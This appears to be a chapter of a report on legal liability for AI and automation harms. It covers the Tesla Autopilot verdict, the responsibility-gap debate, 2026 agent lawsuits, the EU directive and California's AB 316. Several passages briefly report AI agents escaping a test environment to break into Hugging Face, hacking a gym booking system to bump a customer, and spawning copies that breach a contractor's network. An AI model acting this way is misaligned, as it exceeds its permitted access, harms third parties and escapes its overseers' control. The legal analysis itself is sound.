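A jury divided responsibility for a fatal Tesla crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

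Tesla blamed McGee, with good reason. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph, that is about 11 seconds. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph speed limit, and he knew that watching for stop signs was his job.

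Other records implicated Tesla. In the three months that McGee owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by stopping, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software allowed drivers to use it on country roads like this one. The car detected the SUV and a pedestrian before the crash but gave no audible warning of them.

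The judge, Beth Bloom, let the claims about the design and the warnings go to trial. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, quotes her as finding that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had won an earlier trial in which the driver had been drinking. In this case, the victims were not in the Tesla.

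#### The missing crash data

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car automatically sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. The snapshot was the most detailed record of the crash, but for years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have this data. In 2024 a hacker working for the lawyers found it within minutes on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along, although one of its engineers testified that someone had probably deleted the copy in its central database.

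Tesla called its handling of the data "clumsy" and denied hiding anything. Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent but made Tesla pay for recovering the data. Tesla thought the snapshot showed that an attentive driver could have reacted, while the victims' lawyers thought it showed that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee.

The victims' lawyers had to find the car's computer and hire a specialist to prove that Tesla had received the file. If the car's owner or an outside service had automatically received a signed receipt like those in Beshane's logging system, the lawyers could have demanded the matching record in the first year.

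#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed $243 million, including $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than cover the victim's loss. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

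Tesla has appealed. Business groups supporting it argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out features that were not customary in 2019:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

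They also argue that such braking might react to hazards that aren't there and cause other crashes. They say companies will add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more. Custom is relevant to what a buyer expects, but it is a weaker defence for the first two features, because Tesla stated in its manual where drivers should use the system and its records showed that McGee was not paying attention. The objection about braking for phantom hazards is more convincing because it concerns a real trade-off.

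The appeal was still pending as of July 2026, the date of the latest update on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also filed in the appeal, and that a state bill with overlapping arguments, which would have limited such liability, failed in March.

The verdict is against the company, so the public learned what Tesla had recorded about McGee but not who decided to allow Autopilot on country roads. The result partly supports Elish's theory. The driver bore two-thirds of the responsibility, but Tesla was still held responsible for the rest.

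### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that there may be nobody to blame for what some machines do. People usually assume that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for its behaviour because they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so at some point neither of them can foresee what it will do. Matthias argues that it would then be unjust to blame them, but that the machine cannot be responsible either.

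One reply is that people can be responsible for using a machine they cannot predict. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is avoidable, because it depends on whether people decide to accept machines for which no one answers. On this view, a company that cannot predict a system's particular errors may still foresee that it will make some, and can limit the damage or choose not to use it.

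The known cases mostly support Johnson. Robodebt did the same simple calculation every time, and TSB's failure was an ordinary IT project gone wrong, so neither creates the gap Matthias described. Uber's software is a better test. Perhaps nobody could have predicted how it would classify Herzberg from one moment to the next. But Uber knew that its system was unfinished and would sometimes fail, which is why it put a person in the car. The company could have foreseen enough risk to keep the second person and the emergency braking.

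Matthias's argument may apply better to agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an assistant speed up her home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and one of the agents connects her to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

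Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to a human "thin" identification, which is what the signed grants and chains of delegation described earlier aim to do. They consider it essential but not enough, because agents will make many decisions that no human considers or could have prevented. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued. The AIs running it would have reason to obey the law, since paying damages would leave them fewer resources for their goals.

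Such a company would give a victim someone to sue, and its human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. However, an owner might give the company almost no money, so a victim could win in court and still receive nothing. Lawmakers would have to require minimum capital or insurance. The company's incentives would also work only on AIs that pursue their goals consistently and care about losing resources.

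The law can therefore require a company to pay for harm caused by an agent even if nobody could reasonably have prevented it. This helps the victim but does not refute Matthias, whose argument is about whether anyone deserves blame.

### AI agents before the courts in 2026

The first important US appeal ruling on an AI agent concerned unauthorised access to computers rather than injury. Amazon sued Perplexity under laws against such access because Perplexity's shopping assistant logged into Amazon accounts on customers' behalf. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but a federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August because Amazon was unlikely to win these claims. The judges reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under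 CFAA* (2026).

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant cannot operate without both the user's direction and instructions from a server. The need for server instructions gives Amazon's side an argument, since the user doesn't control them. The ruling concerns only what "access" means in these laws, not who pays if an agent orders the wrong product or deletes a file.

The reasoning still matters to the complaints manager at the lender. If a court treats the person who gives an agent a task as the one who acts, she needs to be able to show what she asked for. A precise grant such as G31 would show that she had not permitted any deletions.

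Responsibility is harder to assign when no user instructed the AI to act. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* mentions an incident, reportedly disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. The US law against computer intrusion requires intent. Law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said in August that no court had yet considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

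It is also unsettled how to divide responsibility between companies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Responsibility could fall on the developer of the model, the cloud provider, the company that adapted the agent, or the user, who presumably did not expect anyone to lose their place.

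In a July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that existing English rules on contracts, negligence and defective products can largely deal with harm caused by AI (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). AI has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a person or company. The statement covers only non-deliberate harms (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*).

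### When the law needs to know who approved what

The type of claim determines whether tracing an AI decision to a particular person helps in court. Under strict liability, the injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Claims based on fault depend on what people did, and often on what they knew or should have known.

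| Type of case | What the claimant, regulator or prosecutor must show | Does it matter who approved what? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Usually not |
| Negligence by a company | Carelessness that caused the harm | Often, as evidence of what staff knew and did |
| Punitive damages | Serious misconduct | Yes, especially what managers knew |
| Action against a senior manager | Failure to take reasonable steps | Yes |
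| Criminal charge against a person | That person's conduct and usually a guilty state of mind | Yes |

The Tesla case involved both strict liability and fault. The claims that went to trial were for strict liability, so the victims did not have to name a careless engineer. But more than 80% of the award was punitive, and Tesla argued that its conduct had not shown the "reckless disregard for human life" that Florida law requires for punitive damages. Records such as the 23 strikeouts therefore matter far more to the punitive damages than a simple division into fault and strict liability would suggest.

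An approval can help either side in a fault claim. The same file may contain a careful test report showing that the company took reasonable steps and an ignored warning showing that it did not. Erpenbach calls a clean process "evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it". She also points out that people may be held responsible for a system that no longer does what they approved, for example when staff start to treat a tool's suggestions as final decisions. She recommends recording at every later review whether the system still has the role that was approved. Approvers and investigators could both use this record to show whether an approver knew about a change and failed to act on it.

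### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares it with the UK's approach and finds that the two reflect different regulatory philosophies.

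The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the electrician with her refused loan. But if AI software in the insulation tester she bought shows a live cable as dead and she burns her hand, she can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

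She would still have to prove a defect, and most of the evidence would be in the manufacturer's hands. The directive helps her in several ways:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the tester was defective.
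3. The court also presumes a defect if the tester broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or its causal role is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it needs good records to do so, such as tests of the exact software version in the claimant's device. Here a trace protects the company, even though the claimant never has to find out who approved the release.

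The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a company might decide to keep fewer records. The third rule partly prevents this. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging required by law, so a missing log can help to establish a defect. But a company still has an incentive not to keep records that no law requires, such as its reasons for changing a prompt.

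The manufacturer is also responsible for software updates as long as it controls them. If an update in the second year caused the fault, the manufacturer cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the tester worked properly when it left the factory. The date and content of each update may therefore matter more than the original approval.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, came into force on 1 January 2026. According to PYMNTS (2026), it stops defendants who built, changed or used an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the AI. Under this law, a company could not escape liability by calling its chatbot a separate entity.

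The law doesn't make these companies automatically liable. They can still argue that their system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The claimant also has to prove the rest of the case. Tesla could still use its main defence, that McGee should have watched the road, because it blames a human.

California's bar on arguing that an AI system acted "on its own" could make traces more valuable to defendants. A lender whose system refused an applicant could not use that defense. It could still argue that the supplier had replaced the model without notice, but it would need records to prove this.

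### Should a review look for someone to blame?

Holding people personally responsible may make them more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), with students who used an automated aid in a simulated flying task. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from relying on the aid. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. So it matters what an approver has to answer for, and Cigna's scorecards measured the wrong thing by showing how fast its doctors cleared cases.

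The threat of punishment can also make people hide mistakes. Uber asked its test drivers to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, but it could fire them for using a phone at the wheel. According to the NTSB, nobody had ever reported Vasquez. In a study of hospital wards published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had more recorded medication errors. She attributed this to nurses on these teams feeling safer reporting them. A low number of reported errors can therefore mean that people are afraid to report them.

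Many software companies use blameless reviews for this reason. The people involved explain what they did and what they knew, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. Similarly, US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash contributed to safety changes, although the agency does not assign fault or legal liability and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident. After discussing the safety problems with investigators and conducting its own reviews, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept the car's original emergency braking switched on, and changed how its software handled emergencies. In a simulation by Uber, the new software braked more than four seconds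 before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Vasquez was convicted more than four years after Uber made these changes, so the conviction could not have caused them.

A blameless review can still name people. If the lender wrote only that "testing was incomplete", it would repeat the fault that Thompson found in the report on the September 11 attacks. The lender can instead write that the configuration approver did not test the new line because the handbook did not assign her that task, and then change the handbook. It can identify her as the person who knows what happened and not punish her.

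Some conduct calls for punishment, such as bypassing a gate, backdating an approval or claiming to have run a test that never took place. The lender should investigate such conduct separately from the blameless review, with different staff. Both inquiries can use the audit trail, but what people say in the blameless review should not go to the disciplinary one. Similarly, Australia's royal commissions can compel witnesses to answer and can name them in public, but courts generally cannot use a witness's answers against that witness.

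Unlike the NTSB's reports, a private company's review may have to be disclosed in a lawsuit, depending on the country and on whether lawyers were involved. The company should tell its staff this before they speak.

Personal liability may also lead people to refuse to sign. This delays releases, but sometimes it means the approval process is working as intended. If the deployment approver will not sign because nobody has tested prompt 12 on irregular incomes, her refusal is useful information. The lender should record it with her reasons and prevent managers from asking someone more willing. If she refuses everything because any error could end her career, the lender is holding her responsible for more than she can control, and should either give her the time and authority to check releases or reduce what she has to answer for.
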